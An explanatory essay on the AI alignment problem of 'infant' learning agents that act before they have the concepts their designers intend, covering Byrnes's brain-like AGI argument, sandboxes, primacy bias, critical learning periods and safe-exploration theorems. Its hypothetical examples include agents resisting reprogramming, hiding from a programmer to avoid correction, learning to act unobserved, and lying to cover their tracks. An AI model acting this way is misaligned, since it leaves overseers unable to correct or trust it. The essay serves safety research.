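# Training an infant AI agent before it has learned the concepts it is meant to pursue, and the role of sandboxes

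## What is an infant AI agent, and why can it not be given its goal at the start?

An infant AI agent is a learning agent that does not yet have the concept its designers want it to pursue. An "agent" here is a program that chooses actions in a real or simulated environment, and a "concept" is a recurring pattern in the program's internal model that stands for some kind of thing, such as dogs or honesty. Suppose a company wants an agent that cares about human flourishing. If the agent starts with no knowledge and learns everything from experience, it will have no concept of humans or of flourishing during the first part of its training. Nobody can make human flourishing its goal during that time, but the agent is already acting and developing preferences.

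The problem belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Steven Byrnes, whom Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes as a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has stated it most fully. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of fifteen posts that he has kept revising into 2026, he asks how people could safely use an artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities) that learned and thought on the same principles as the human brain.

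The idea of educating a machine from childhood is much older. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing suggested writing a "child machine" and then educating it, instead of trying to imitate the adult mind directly. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and imagined a teacher who trained the machine partly by rewards and punishments. Because these carry very little information, he thought the teacher would also need another channel, such as a language for giving orders. He expected the teacher to know little about what was happening inside the machine. Turing treated these as problems of teaching, but they also become safety problems if the machine can do real damage before its training is finished.

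### The parts of the agent, and one learning step

Most of the discussion assumes a model-based reinforcement learning agent. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical score, and changes to get higher scores in future. A model-based program can also predict the results of an action before taking it.

An imaginary kitchen robot has a sugar sensor on its gripper. Its programmers have written one line of code that gives it 1 point when the sensor detects sugar and 0 otherwise. That line is the reward function, the part of the program that scores what happens to the agent. The robot's world-model is a learned network that uses camera images to predict what will happen after a given action. Its value function is another learned network, which estimates how much reward is likely to follow from a state, thought or plan. The planner proposes actions, predicts the result of each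 with the world-model, scores those results with the value function, and chooses the action with the highest score.

Now put the robot in front of an open jar, early in training. The value function gives this situation 0.2, hardly more than anything else. The planner proposes rolling away, nudging the jar and reaching into it. The world-model's predictions are vague for all of these, but reaching in comes out slightly ahead, so the robot reaches in. The sensor detects sugar and the reward function returns 1. The world-model then adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine what a neural network computes) so that it would have predicted the scene a little better. The value function adjusts too, by a standard rule called temporal-difference learning:

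new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + discount × value of the next state − old value)

The quantity in brackets measures how much better things went than the value function had estimated. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, the next state has a value of 0.1, and the discount, which makes later reward count for a bit less than immediate reward, is 0.9. The quantity in brackets is then 1 + 0.09 − 0.2 = 0.89, so the value of standing before an open jar rises from 0.2 to about 0.65.

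Another day the robot opens a cupboard that the value function had rated at 0 and finds the open jar inside. No sugar has touched the sensor, so the reward is 0. But the robot has moved from a situation valued at 0 to one valued at 0.65, so the same rule raises the value of the closed cupboard to about 0.29. After enough experiences like this, the planner will steer the robot toward cupboards and jars, even though no programmer wrote any code about them.

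Byrnes uses the psychologists' word "valence" for the positive or negative value that the value function gives to a thought or concept. The jar now has positive valence. In this account, an agent has something as a goal when the corresponding concept has high valence, so that plans involving it score well. The reward function caused the concept to gain that valence, but the goal is in the learned parts. *Two subsystems*, the third post in Byrnes's series, makes the same distinction using the wish to get out of debt. There is no innate circuit for debt, and the wish arises from innate drives working on concepts that the person has learned.

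The robot is far simpler than anything Byrnes has in mind. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, he wrote that a brain-like AGI would not match any algorithm known today, but that in the respects that matter for safety it would resemble an existing method, actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. "Actor-critic" means that one component proposes what to do and another evaluates it. He adds that the value function would be multi-dimensional, producing several estimates at once, whereas the robot's produces a single number.

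### Learning from scratch

When the robot first switches on, its world-model and value function are random numbers. Byrnes calls this starting condition "learning from scratch" and defines it in the second post, *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*. A system learns from scratch if its outputs are at first helpful no more often than chance, and become useful only through what it learns during its lifetime. A deep neural network with random initial weights fits the definition. So does an empty flash drive, because it holds no useful information until somebody saves some to it.

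A system that learns from scratch starts without useful content, but Byrnes distinguishes this from being a blank slate. Designers can still build in a great deal, including the learning rules, the large-scale wiring, and learning rates that differ from one part to another. Byrnes would still count a cortex with 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 places as learning from scratch.

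The learning doesn't have to be about the outside world either. Byrnes imagines a bird that hatches with a brainstem circuit that can score how good a song is, but without knowing how to sing one. The bird makes noises, the circuit scores them, and the bird learns to sing by trial and error. Most people would call the song innate, even though the bird learned to sing it from scratch. The circuit is a reward function in the sense used above. This is the fortunate case for a designer, because a fixed circuit can recognise the desired result on the first day.

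### Why the reward function cannot refer to human flourishing

Programmers write the reward function before training begins. Byrnes speaks of a "reward function slot" in the source code, into which they can put whatever they like. For the kitchen robot the slot is easy to fill:

`reward = 1 if sugar_sensor > 0.3 else 0`

The sensor reading is a number that exists from the first moment, and the programmer knows where to find it and what it means. Now try the same for human flourishing:

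`reward = 1 if ??? else 0`

On the day the programmer writes this line, no pattern in the world-model stands for people, so the line has nothing to refer to.

Waiting does not by itself solve the problem. The pattern may well exist after a year of training, but nothing marks it as the one the programmer wants. Byrnes describes the mature world-model as a mountain of unlabelled information, ranging from the usual colour of tyres to tricks for a kind of maths problem that nobody could easily describe. No human put the entries there, so nobody knows where they are, and a second training run from different random weights would store them differently. Byrnes is glad that researchers try to decode the entries one by one, but warns against relying on this, because there would be millions of entries and the agent would keep changing them as it ran.

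Animals show what a designer can and cannot do under this restriction. A mouse runs from an expanding dark blob in the upper part of its visual field, which is often a bird coming down. Byrnes argues that if the visual cortex learns from scratch, the genome could not have built this reflex on it. Cortical neurons may or may not come to represent expanding dark blobs, and the genome contains no information about which ones would. So the mouse has a second, cruder visual system in its brainstem, with a fixed blob detector wired to a running-away circuit. Taste works similarly, with one processing area in the cortex and another in the brainstem. On this account, an engineer would want this duplication, though some authors regard it as clumsy evolutionary design.

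Fixed detectors, however, can detect only simple things, such as sweetness, pain and looming shapes. They cannot detect grades, debt, popularity or soy sauce (Byrnes's list) unless some indirect route connects them to something simpler that a detector can pick up. Natural selection faced the same limit. The ideal drive for reproductive success would have been a direct desire for many descendants, but humans have hunger, pain and social instincts instead, because the genome cannot pick out the neurons that will represent descendants, and some people never form the concept at all. Byrnes's table of drives that a programmer might want to give a future AGI includes doing whatever a human supervisor wants, with a note that no one knows how to implement this one.

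Developers can build a trained language model into the reward function and have it read a record of the agent's behaviour and score that behaviour for its effect on human flourishing. The reward function then contains the concept, in whatever form the language model has learned it, but the agent still does not. The infant agent receives high and low numbers without understanding what they measure, and positive valence goes to whatever patterns in its own world-model happen to accompany the high ones, much as it went to the jar.

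### The bootstrapping problem

Byrnes calls this a "bootstrapping" problem. The designers can't give the concept of human flourishing a high valence until the agent is smart enough to have learned it, and something else has to keep the agent safe until then. In the last post of the series, *Conclusion*, he writes that while the designers are still trying to shape its preferences, an "infant AGI" will be "thrashing around in the best case", and in the worst case planning dangerously against their interests. He would therefore like it to spend this period in a secure sandbox, a computing environment that restricts what the program can reach.

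The agent needs some drives before it learns the right concept. Byrnes thinks an AGI will need an innate curiosity drive early in training. A knowledgeable agent trying to invent a better solar cell will look for new information because experience has taught it that information helps. An agent with no knowledge has had no such experience, so it needs a built-in drive to explore. Curiosity alone may be too undirected. A purely curious agent might study the shapes of clouds forever and ignore people. Byrnes therefore expects that designers will probably add a drive to attend to human activity or language, like the mechanism that seems to draw newborns' attention to faces. An agent built this way would be active from the start, and every reward would attach some valence to whatever concepts it had by then.

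### Infancy is relative to a concept

Unlike a human infant, which is bad at nearly everything, an AI agent can be an infant with respect to one goal and superhuman at another. DeepMind's AlphaZero, presented in 2017, started with random weights and the rules of Go, and became superhuman at the game within days by playing against itself. Its reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, which a few lines of code can compute from the final position, so its designers had no bootstrapping problem for the goal of winning. But AlphaZero remained an infant with respect to human flourishing, because its whole experience consisted of stones on a grid, which could not have given it a concept of a person.

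AlphaZero is an imperfect example because its programmers supplied the rules, so it did not have to learn how its games worked. MuZero, a successor from the same company, learned its own model of each game and played Go just as well. Like AlphaZero, it had no concept of a person. Reward and data determine what such a program becomes good at. Byrnes points out that the same learning algorithm can master chess or Go, depending on the reward signal and inputs it gets.

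Board games show that an agent can be very good at something while still far from having the intended concept, but they don't show how wide this gap would be in an open world. An agent that operates among people has a strong reason to learn about them early, because they speak to it, obstruct it and move its things, and it would predict badly if its world-model left them out. It might therefore acquire general competence and a concept of "person" at about the same time. But designers will usually want it to pursue something subtler than "person", such as consent. A program could become skilled at finding faults in other people's software well before anything in its world-model represented consent.

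Having a concept is also a matter of degree, so an agent's infancy has no sharp end. The agent might first have a pattern for "true sentence", later one for "sentence that the speaker believes", and only much later a concept that a thoughtful adult would accept as honesty.

### Which systems the problem concerns

The problem is most severe for agents that start with random weights and learn by reinforcement, because they act from the beginning and have to learn their concepts from the consequences. It takes a different form in large language models, which learn from a vast body of human text before developers train them to pursue anything. They probably already have internal patterns for honesty or flourishing when reward-based training begins, so the difficulty is getting that training to tie the model's goals to the right pattern.

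Brain-like AGI, the case that worries Byrnes most, does not exist, though engineers may one day build it. The idea rests on his hypothesis that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume, chiefly the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, learns from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem do not. One of his arguments is that an adult cerebellum has some 50 billion tiny neurons called granule cells, and a genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify the connections of each one. If the fine wiring is random, whatever receives the output of those cells has to learn how to use it.

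Byrnes names the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker as likely opponents of this view, since they hold that evolution equipped the mind with innate cognitive modules. Other researchers speak of "evolutionary pretraining", which implies that the cortex starts out with useful skills. Byrnes counts computational neuroscientists such as Randall O'Reilly as allies, but he finds it surprisingly hard to tell where the field as a whole stands. As far as he knows, no one has yet published a careful, well-researched check of his neuroscience. In the concluding post, he says that readers should discard the rest of the series if the neuroscience is badly wrong.

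That seems harsher than necessary for the bootstrapping problem. The argument requires only an agent whose world-model starts out empty and fills up by learning, and engineers have built many of those, however the cortex works. The dispute about brains bears on the narrower question of whether an AGI modelled on the brain would have to start that way. If evolution put useful concepts into the cortex in advance, engineers might find out how and do the same, which would make their agents' infancy shorter or milder. Byrnes would welcome a way to start from something other than random numbers. One of the research programmes he recommends is building a very large, open-source world-model that humans can read, partly because designers might be able to start an agent with it, labels included. He also says it is far from clear to him that any approach of this kind will be possible.

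## What harm could an agent do before it understands what is wanted of it?

An infant agent could break things by accident before its designers can give it the goal they intend. Once it plans well, it could skilfully pursue whatever it happens to value and obstruct people who try to correct it. It could also keep its early preferences after it learns the intended concept. An argument against one of these risks may not apply to the others.

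An agent can cause accidents without any skill. On its first day, the kitchen robot rates almost everything near zero and predicts badly, so its choice between rolling away and pulling a pan of hot oil off the stove is nearly random. It has no concept of oil, burns or people. A built-in drive to explore can make this worse. Many such drives reward outcomes that the world-model failed to predict. With a drive like that, the robot gets more reward from a falling pan than from a quiet kitchen. In *The technical alignment problem*, the tenth post in his series, Byrnes describes curiosity as a reward that adds to the safety problems. How bad an accident gets depends on what the agent can reach. An equally ignorant program with a command line on a hospital's server could delete patient records with one random command, and some losses of this kind are permanent.

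In the same post, Byrnes illustrates the danger from competent plans with an AGI that wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer opening her laptop. The agent considers letting her reprogram it. Its world-model predicts that it would then stop working on cancer, making a cure less likely, so the thought scores badly and the agent drops it. The thought of tricking her into leaving the program alone scores well, so the agent works out the details. It can reach this plan without being hostile to the programmer or wanting to survive for its own sake.

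The same problem can arise when the goal involves sugar instead of cancer. Suppose the robot can now predict a week ahead, and its programmer is waiting at the charging dock to delete the line of code about sugar. Its world-model predicts two jars of sugar in the coming week if it rolls to the dock, and twenty if it stays behind the fridge until she has gone home, so the planner chooses to stay.

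Many different goals lead to the same sub-goals, such as avoiding shutdown, avoiding reprogramming, and gaining knowledge, money or influence. This pattern is called "instrumental convergence". Byrnes adds that it arises from preferences about the future, especially the future weeks or months away, because pursuing these sub-goals takes time to become useful and doesn't help a robot that plans only five seconds ahead.

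An agent's early goals may persist after it learns what is wanted of it, because understanding a goal is different from adopting it. Byrnes borrows a thought experiment from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which aliens land and prove that they created humanity but made a mistake, since they meant humans to eat their children. They ask everyone to line up to be corrected. People would understand what their makers had intended, but they would fight the correction. A robot that has spent a year valuing sugar might likewise learn what the household wants without caring about it.

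### The case for a harmless infancy

In *Safe Baby AGI*, Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015) argue that the early stage is not very dangerous. They were responding to proposals to slow or stop AGI research until theorists could guarantee safety. They think no such guarantee is possible, because an AGI would keep adapting to surroundings that nobody can fully predict. They expect the first AGI to start with little knowledge, like the child in Turing's plan, and hope that education will make it safe.

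Bieger and colleagues argue that every AI is fallible, because computation takes energy, hardware and time, and intelligent computation also takes knowledge. A newly started AGI has no experience and only the resources that people have given it. To threaten humanity, it would have to grow enormously by acquiring hardware, software, knowledge or skill, and people can watch for that. They think an infant AI couldn't charm its keepers or hide its intelligence, so the keepers could easily detect it gathering resources, learning about warfare or radically improving itself. They also say that even in the most grandiose forecasts, an AI doesn't go from relatively harmless to a threat to human existence in a single step. The keepers would therefore have a chance to intervene, and Bieger and colleagues say they should let the AI develop only as far as they feel comfortable.

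Bieger and colleagues doubt that even a capable AI would attack. It might be busy with more promising projects, or regard humans as partners. It would also know that a failed attack could lead to its own destruction, that merely gathering information about attacking might reveal its plans, and that a stronger AI might be lying in wait.

This argument covers only threats to humanity's existence. It doesn't address smaller accidents, such as a kitchen fire, which the agent's keepers would have to prevent by limiting what it can access.

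Byrnes thinks an infant AGI would thrash about at best and plan against its designers at worst. In the concluding post of his series, he still hopes that by the time an agent can break out of an imperfect sandbox, its designers will have given it a motive not to. He is much less confident about how long they would have to do this.

### How long infancy would last

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes predicts a new kind of AI that differs from language models and resembles the learning algorithm of the human cortex. He guesses that a version with human ability and speed would run on something like one consumer gaming GPU, and that the same hardware could train it from random weights. That would be a thousandth of the computing power developers were using to train language models in 2022. He expects programmers to speed up and parallelise the training early on, so that it takes perhaps a couple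 of weeks to get from random weights to the level of a human adult.

If an agent went through the equivalent of an eighteen-year childhood in two weeks, at an even pace, it would grow up by more than a year each day. Staff who went home on Friday evening would return on Monday to an agent more than three years older.

Byrnes also estimates that it will take 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the first version that looks at all like AGI to superintelligence (AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field). By his account, the scenario *AI 2027* has millions of person-years filling the same gap. He thinks going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence will take at most about two years, and he does not rule out a single training run that gets from proto-AGI to superintelligence within a week.

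If he is right about the hardware, an agent with modest resources could still have more than modest abilities. An agent that needs only one gaming GPU doesn't have to acquire a data centre first, so its keepers would have no such attempt to detect. Two weeks is not long for people to study what they see and agree on a response, even though Bieger and colleagues were right that nobody acquires knowledge instantly.

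The estimate is a guess about a machine nobody has built. It depends on Byrnes's opinions about which computations the brain performs, and on the observation that humans invented farming, science and computers with a single brain design, which had to fit into a rather small genome. He says that probably more than 95 per cent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance instead expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence.

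There is also a good argument for a longer infancy. Engineers rarely find the most efficient version of a method first. A wasteful version of the new algorithm, running on a large cluster, would probably do valuable work a year or more before anyone could train the full algorithm on a gaming GPU, giving people time to learn from it. The brain evolved in small steps, which suggests that partial versions would work to some degree. Byrnes replies that whatever kept the algorithm from reaching superintelligence would also keep it from using language or doing intellectual work that language models can't. An incomplete version would then look unimpressive until it was nearly finished. That follows if the missing parts are useless without one another, and nobody yet knows whether they are.

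Even a two-week training run would pass through every level of ability between harmless and threatening. Designers could save and test a copy every hour, so it might still be literally true that no single step leads from one to the other. But they would have to be willing to stop the run. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes assumes that once one group had a brain-like AGI, others would have one within a year or two at most, and quite possibly within months. He expects deliberate caution to gain months, and only if the leading group kept its algorithm secret and was willing to use its lead for testing.

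### Watching the agent grow

Bieger and colleagues write that an agent would gain access to vast amounts of knowledge once it had both learned to read and gained internet access. For an agent that can already read, that takes only one rather ordinary step, plugging in a network cable. They leave it to the keepers to prevent this, so their confidence about single steps depends on the keepers succeeding.

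It is harder to check what an agent knows than whether it has a network connection, because its world-model has no labels and nobody can look up whether it contains a way to disable an alarm. Testers can watch what the agent does, but Byrnes points out that a system that keeps learning may fail to understand something on the day of the test and work it out later. If his estimates of training speed are right, a reassuring result could be out of date within days.

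Bieger and colleagues also assume that an infant cannot conceal anything. But an agent can learn evasive behaviour without understanding what it is evading. Suppose a person in the kitchen always takes the open jar away before the robot gets to it. The robot gets a reward of 0 and ends up in a situation with a value of 0, so the quantity in brackets in the learning rule is 0 + 0 − 0.65. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of an open jar with a person present drops from 0.65 to about 0.33. The value of an open jar in an empty kitchen stays at 0.65. The robot can tell the two situations apart with only a pattern for a tall moving shape. The planner then chooses empty kitchens over occupied ones, so people see less of what the robot does.

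A camera on the ceiling would easily catch this, so Bieger and colleagues are probably right about very young agents. Detection gets harder when the agent's world-model includes the camera. In his 2026 notes, Byrnes imagines programmers who already have a powerful brain-like AGI in the laboratory. It lies, cheats and covers its tracks whenever that increases its reward. The programmers know about this but can't fix it, and Byrnes says that assuming they know is optimistic.

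### Skill without the intended concept

Whether an infant agent could outwit people depends on the order in which it learns concepts. To avoid correction, it needs concepts of the programmer, the laptop and its own future behaviour. It will probably learn these before subtler concepts such as consent, so it could learn how to outwit people before it has any good concept of what would be best for them.

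Tricking a programmer reliably takes a good model of what she wants and believes, which brings the agent close to the intended concept. An agent that can deceive a careful programmer may therefore be near the end of its infancy. The danger doesn't end there, though, because the agent could use its understanding of her wishes merely to predict what she will do.

Bieger and colleagues' reasons for expecting restraint apply better to an experienced agent than to a young one. An infant may not know how likely its plan is to fail, and even a hopeless attempt can do damage. The agent also risks little by trying small evasions, such as waiting behind the fridge.

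Bieger and colleagues think an AI is unlikely to consider using skills it doesn't have and hasn't been taught. But the robot that prefers empty kitchens developed that preference without being taught. *Position Paper: Bounded Alignment* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that general intelligence requires open-ended behaviour, self-motivation and lifelong learning, and that these will inevitably make an agent capable of dangerous behaviour, even if its builders want it only to serve human needs.

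### Early training that leaves a mark

Bieger and colleagues think an AGI's keepers have great influence over what it learns, especially at the beginning. If so, the keepers' early mistakes might be hard to undo. Two older sets of experiments show that early training can leave lasting damage, at least to a network's abilities.

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated four-legged body to run using Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm from the same broad family as the kitchen robot's. Normally the algorithm updates its networks once for every step the body takes. In a second condition, the researchers collected 100 data points, updated the networks 100,000 times on those alone, and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new steps.

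Nikishin and colleagues acknowledge that no engineer would train an agent that way. But less extreme training, with nine updates per step, also produced an agent that performed poorly. To find out whether it had collected bad data or had failed to learn from good data, they gave its stored experience to a fresh agent with random weights. The fresh agent improved rapidly and came close to the best possible performance, which showed that the data was good enough and that the old agent's networks could no longer learn from it.

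Their remedy was to periodically reset some or all of the agent's networks to random values but keep the stored experience. On 26 Atari games, this raised one agent's average score, taken over the middle half of the results, from 0.380 to 0.478. On tasks with simulated bodies, the average for Soft Actor-Critic rose from 501 to 656, though the margins of error overlapped. The average for an agent that learned from images rose from 569 to 762. The benefit varied by task, and a simulated cheetah ran about as well without resets.

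Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) had earlier found something similar in image classifiers, in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*. They imitated a cataract by shrinking colour images from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging them again. They trained the network on these blurred images for some number of epochs (passes through the data), then on clear ones for 160 more. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network's final error was as much as three times the usual level. When they moved a 40-epoch period of blur to different points in training, it did the most damage at around epoch 30 and little or none later.

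To explain this, Achille and colleagues measured Fisher information, which is high for weights where a small change strongly affects the network's output. The total across the network rose steeply at first and then fell, even while accuracy was still improving slowly, and sensitivity to blur followed the same curve. A network trained on blurred images came to rely on its top layer. Switching to clear images early enough moved the strong connections back to the middle layers, where normal training puts them, but switching too late left them where they were.

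Later work has confirmed the effects but made them harder to explain. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found such periods in networks that only multiply and add. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) addresses how to identify when the periods occur. As for the primacy bias, the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that researchers have moved away from blaming overfitting to early data. They now look for measurable faults, such as "dead" neurons, which have stopped responding to any input, or weights that have grown too large. On this view, the agent has partly lost the ability to learn anything new, rather than becoming attached to its first experiences in particular.

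### From skills to goals

None of these experiments changed the network's goal partway through training and then tested whether it still pursued the old one. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the reward function stayed the same throughout, so the damaged agents were just bad at getting the reward. The experiments show that early training can permanently spoil a skill, but they don't show that an early goal will last.

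Achille and colleagues also found, however, that networks can recover from some kinds of bad early training. They first trained networks with shuffled labels, so that pictures of one class carried the name of another. Once they restored the right labels, the networks soon recovered fully. Networks also recovered from early training on upside-down images. Valence is in some ways like a label on a concept, so changing it may be fairly easy once the concept exists. The blur experiment raises a different worry, that an agent whose early experience lacked social detail might never form a good concept of consent.

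But unlike a picture classifier, the robot influences what it sees. Because it prefers empty kitchens, it meets fewer people, so it learns less about them and has fewer chances to correct its low estimate of their company. An early preference could therefore last even if the network had lost none of its ability to learn.

A capable agent might also preserve an old preference by planning. In his 2026 notes, Byrnes says he thinks an AGI will need both desires about future outcomes and desires to be a certain sort of agent, such as an honest one, but he worries that the desires about outcomes will override the others in the long run. In the same way, the robot's old desire for a future full of jars might override a habit of asking permission that it learned late.

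Resetting the value function while keeping the world-model might remove such a desire. Nikishin and colleagues' agents recovered quickly after resets because they kept their stored experience, so the robot might not have to start learning from scratch. But for a while it would act without direction while knowing far more than it did on its first day. And if it could predict the reset, it would have the same reason to prevent it as the AGI that wanted to cure cancer.

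## Can an agent explore without making irreversible mistakes?

An infant agent has to try things to learn, and some of them may lead to traps, states from which the agent or the world cannot recover. Even a low rate of blind experimentation becomes dangerous over a long training run.

Suppose an agent acts at random on 1 per cent of its steps, and 1 in 1,000 random actions leads into a trap. Its chance of falling into a trap on each step is 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. The probability that it survives 100,000 steps is 0.99999^100,000, or about 37 per cent. Over a million steps, which take little more than a day at ten steps a second, that probability drops to about 0.005 per cent.

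An agent can reduce this risk by exploring less as time goes on. If it acts at random with probability 1/t at step t, it makes about 14 random moves in its first million steps and has a nearly 99 per cent chance of surviving them. But the expected number of random moves, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, so the agent still falls into a trap eventually. If the probability is 1/t² instead, the expected number stays below 1.65, and the agent has a better than 99.8 per cent chance of surviving forever. However, it will only ever make one or two random moves, so it may never find out what most of its actions do.

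*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) points out that even an agent following the 1/t schedule may miss features of the world that appear more and more rarely. If a door opens only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the agent will make, on average, only one random move in front of the open door, no matter how long it runs.

### Why cleverer exploration does not remove the danger

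Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a simple example in which every exploration rule fails. An agent has two buttons. In one world, button A gives a reward of 1 each time it is pressed, and button B traps the agent in a state where the reward is always 0. In the other world, the buttons are swapped. The agent cannot tell which world it is in until it presses a button, and whichever button it tries first, there is one world in which that button traps it.

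Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assumption. Some of it assumes the environment is ergodic, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. Other work divides time into episodes and resets the world after each one. Kosoy notes that algorithms with good guarantees for broad classes of episodic problems eventually enter every trap they encounter.

Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers far more complicated worlds. It concerns agents that are "strongly asymptotically optimal", meaning that in every computable environment, with probability 1:

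V\*(history so far) − V(history so far) → 0

V is the value of the agent's policy, its expected discounted future reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and V\* is the best value anyone could achieve from the same position. This is a fairly modest standard, because an agent already stuck in a trap meets it by doing as well as possible there. The theorem has three assumptions:

- At each step the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, with computable probabilities. It may change over time and need never reset.
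- The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal across all such environments.
- In the true environment, no course of action has a value approaching 1, which would mean near-maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven assumption.

Then, for any event E, with probability 1, either E happens or E becomes inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that no recognisable, recurring situation remains in which some fixed course of action would bring about E with at least some fixed probability. If E is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in Cohen and colleagues' word, "incapacitated". They reason that an advanced agent in the real world that can no longer get itself destroyed must have lost much of its power to act.

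The proof starts by showing that the agent must try everything. Suppose it only ever reaches behind the stove 50 times, although the opportunity keeps coming back. A second world could match the real one until the 51st attempt and then give the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes that attempt, so it has the same experiences in both worlds and acts the same way. In the second world, it keeps passing up a value of 1 and, by the No Heaven assumption, gets less than that. It therefore falls short of optimal in a computable world, which contradicts the guarantee. The same argument works for any finite number of attempts, so the agent must keep reaching behind the stove forever.

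Repeated attempts make the agent's destruction almost certain. While E remains accessible, some course of action causes it with a probability of at least ε, and the agent keeps repeating that course of action. Its probability of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. If ε is 1 per cent, the agent has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 500 attempts. Cohen and colleagues also prove a slightly weaker result for agents that are optimal only on average over time.

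The theorem doesn't establish when the disaster will happen, and a designer can avoid its conclusion by giving up the guarantee. AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable world-model and maximises expected reward, has no such guarantee and may stop exploring when another experiment no longer seems worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues find this reasonable. One of them remembers wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough and deciding not to test it, but he already knew something about falling. An infant agent's judgement of which experiments to skip is only as good as the beliefs it started with, so someone has to supply the missing knowledge or remove the traps.

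Caregivers let toddlers explore but try to protect them from irreversible harm. Adolph, Cole and colleagues (2012), in *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, observed children aged 12 to 19 months during free play and counted an average of 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. Few of these falls matter. Watanabe (2020), in *Common Ground*, reports from a lecture by Adolph that in 91 per cent of falls neither baby nor caregiver reacts. Cohen and colleagues observe that parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that she might break an arm but not her neck, until she knows enough to judge the remaining dangers herself.

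### Asking a mentor

Kosoy's answer to the two-button problem is to let the agent delegate to an adviser. On each round the agent either acts itself or watches the adviser act in its place. The adviser must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must have a probability of more than ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. A safe adviser can meet these conditions even if it is rather bad at the task.

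The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the adviser behaves. It picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, then picks again. It makes a move itself only if the adviser might make that move under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise, it delegates the move to the adviser. In the two-button example, a safe adviser would press only A in the first world and only B in the second. The agent therefore delegates once, sees the adviser press A, and rules out the second world, after which it can press A by itself.

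Kosoy measures performance by regret, the gap between the reward the agent gets and the reward the best policy would get. With discount factor γ, the agent plans over a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. Total regret grows no faster than the 3/4 power of this horizon, and the number of delegations no faster than the 1/4 power. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the limit on regret rises 1,000-fold and the limit on delegations tenfold. As the horizon grows, the average regret per step and the share of steps the agent delegates therefore both shrink toward zero.

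The constants are much less encouraging. Kosoy's bound on the average regret per step is proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4), multiplied by a factor that grows slightly faster than the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. A kitchen with twenty yes-or-no unknowns gives about a million hypotheses, so the factor is at least a billion. Even with every other factor set to 1, the bound gives no useful guarantee until the horizon exceeds about 10^36 steps. The algorithm may do far better than its bound. The proof also requires finite numbers of states and actions, and a correct hypothesis on the list.

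Cohen and colleagues built an agent for unrestricted computable worlds, called Mentee, that explores only by deferring to a mentor. It is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more from the mentor's next moves. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid where each square had a 20 per cent chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and moved at random among the other squares. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and it deferred on about 7 per cent of steps. Only its exploration is safe, however, and when Mentee acts by itself it may still walk into a trap because it has generalised badly from what it has seen.

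Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address that remaining danger. Their agent ranks its world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover a fraction β of its belief, say 95 per cent. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case:

policy = the π that maximises the minimum of V(π) over the models it has kept

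To decide whether to ask for help, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It defers to the mentor if that estimate exceeds the agent's worst-case estimate of its own performance by a random margin, or if that worst-case estimate is zero.

Suppose nobody in the robot's experience has ever put a metal bowl in the microwave. One of its world-models agrees with the true one in every respect until a bowl goes in, and then predicts zero reward forever. Nothing the robot has seen counts against this gloomy model, so it keeps a fixed share, c, of the true model's probability. If β is high enough to include it, any plan to microwave the bowl has a worst case of zero, so the robot does something else or asks the mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent will never be the one to cause a given unprecedented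 event, with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the probability that the agent gave the true world-model at the start. If w were 0.1 and c were 0.01, β would have to be 0.99999 to bring the risk down to 1 per cent. Designers could raise w by having the mentor take all the actions for a time at the start.

This result suits an infant agent unusually well, because neither the agent nor its designers need a concept of what is bad. The event only has to be new, and simple enough for one of the agent's models to detect. But the rule blocks harmless new events as well as harmful ones. Cohen and Hutter also say that their agent is tractable only with very simple sets of world-models.

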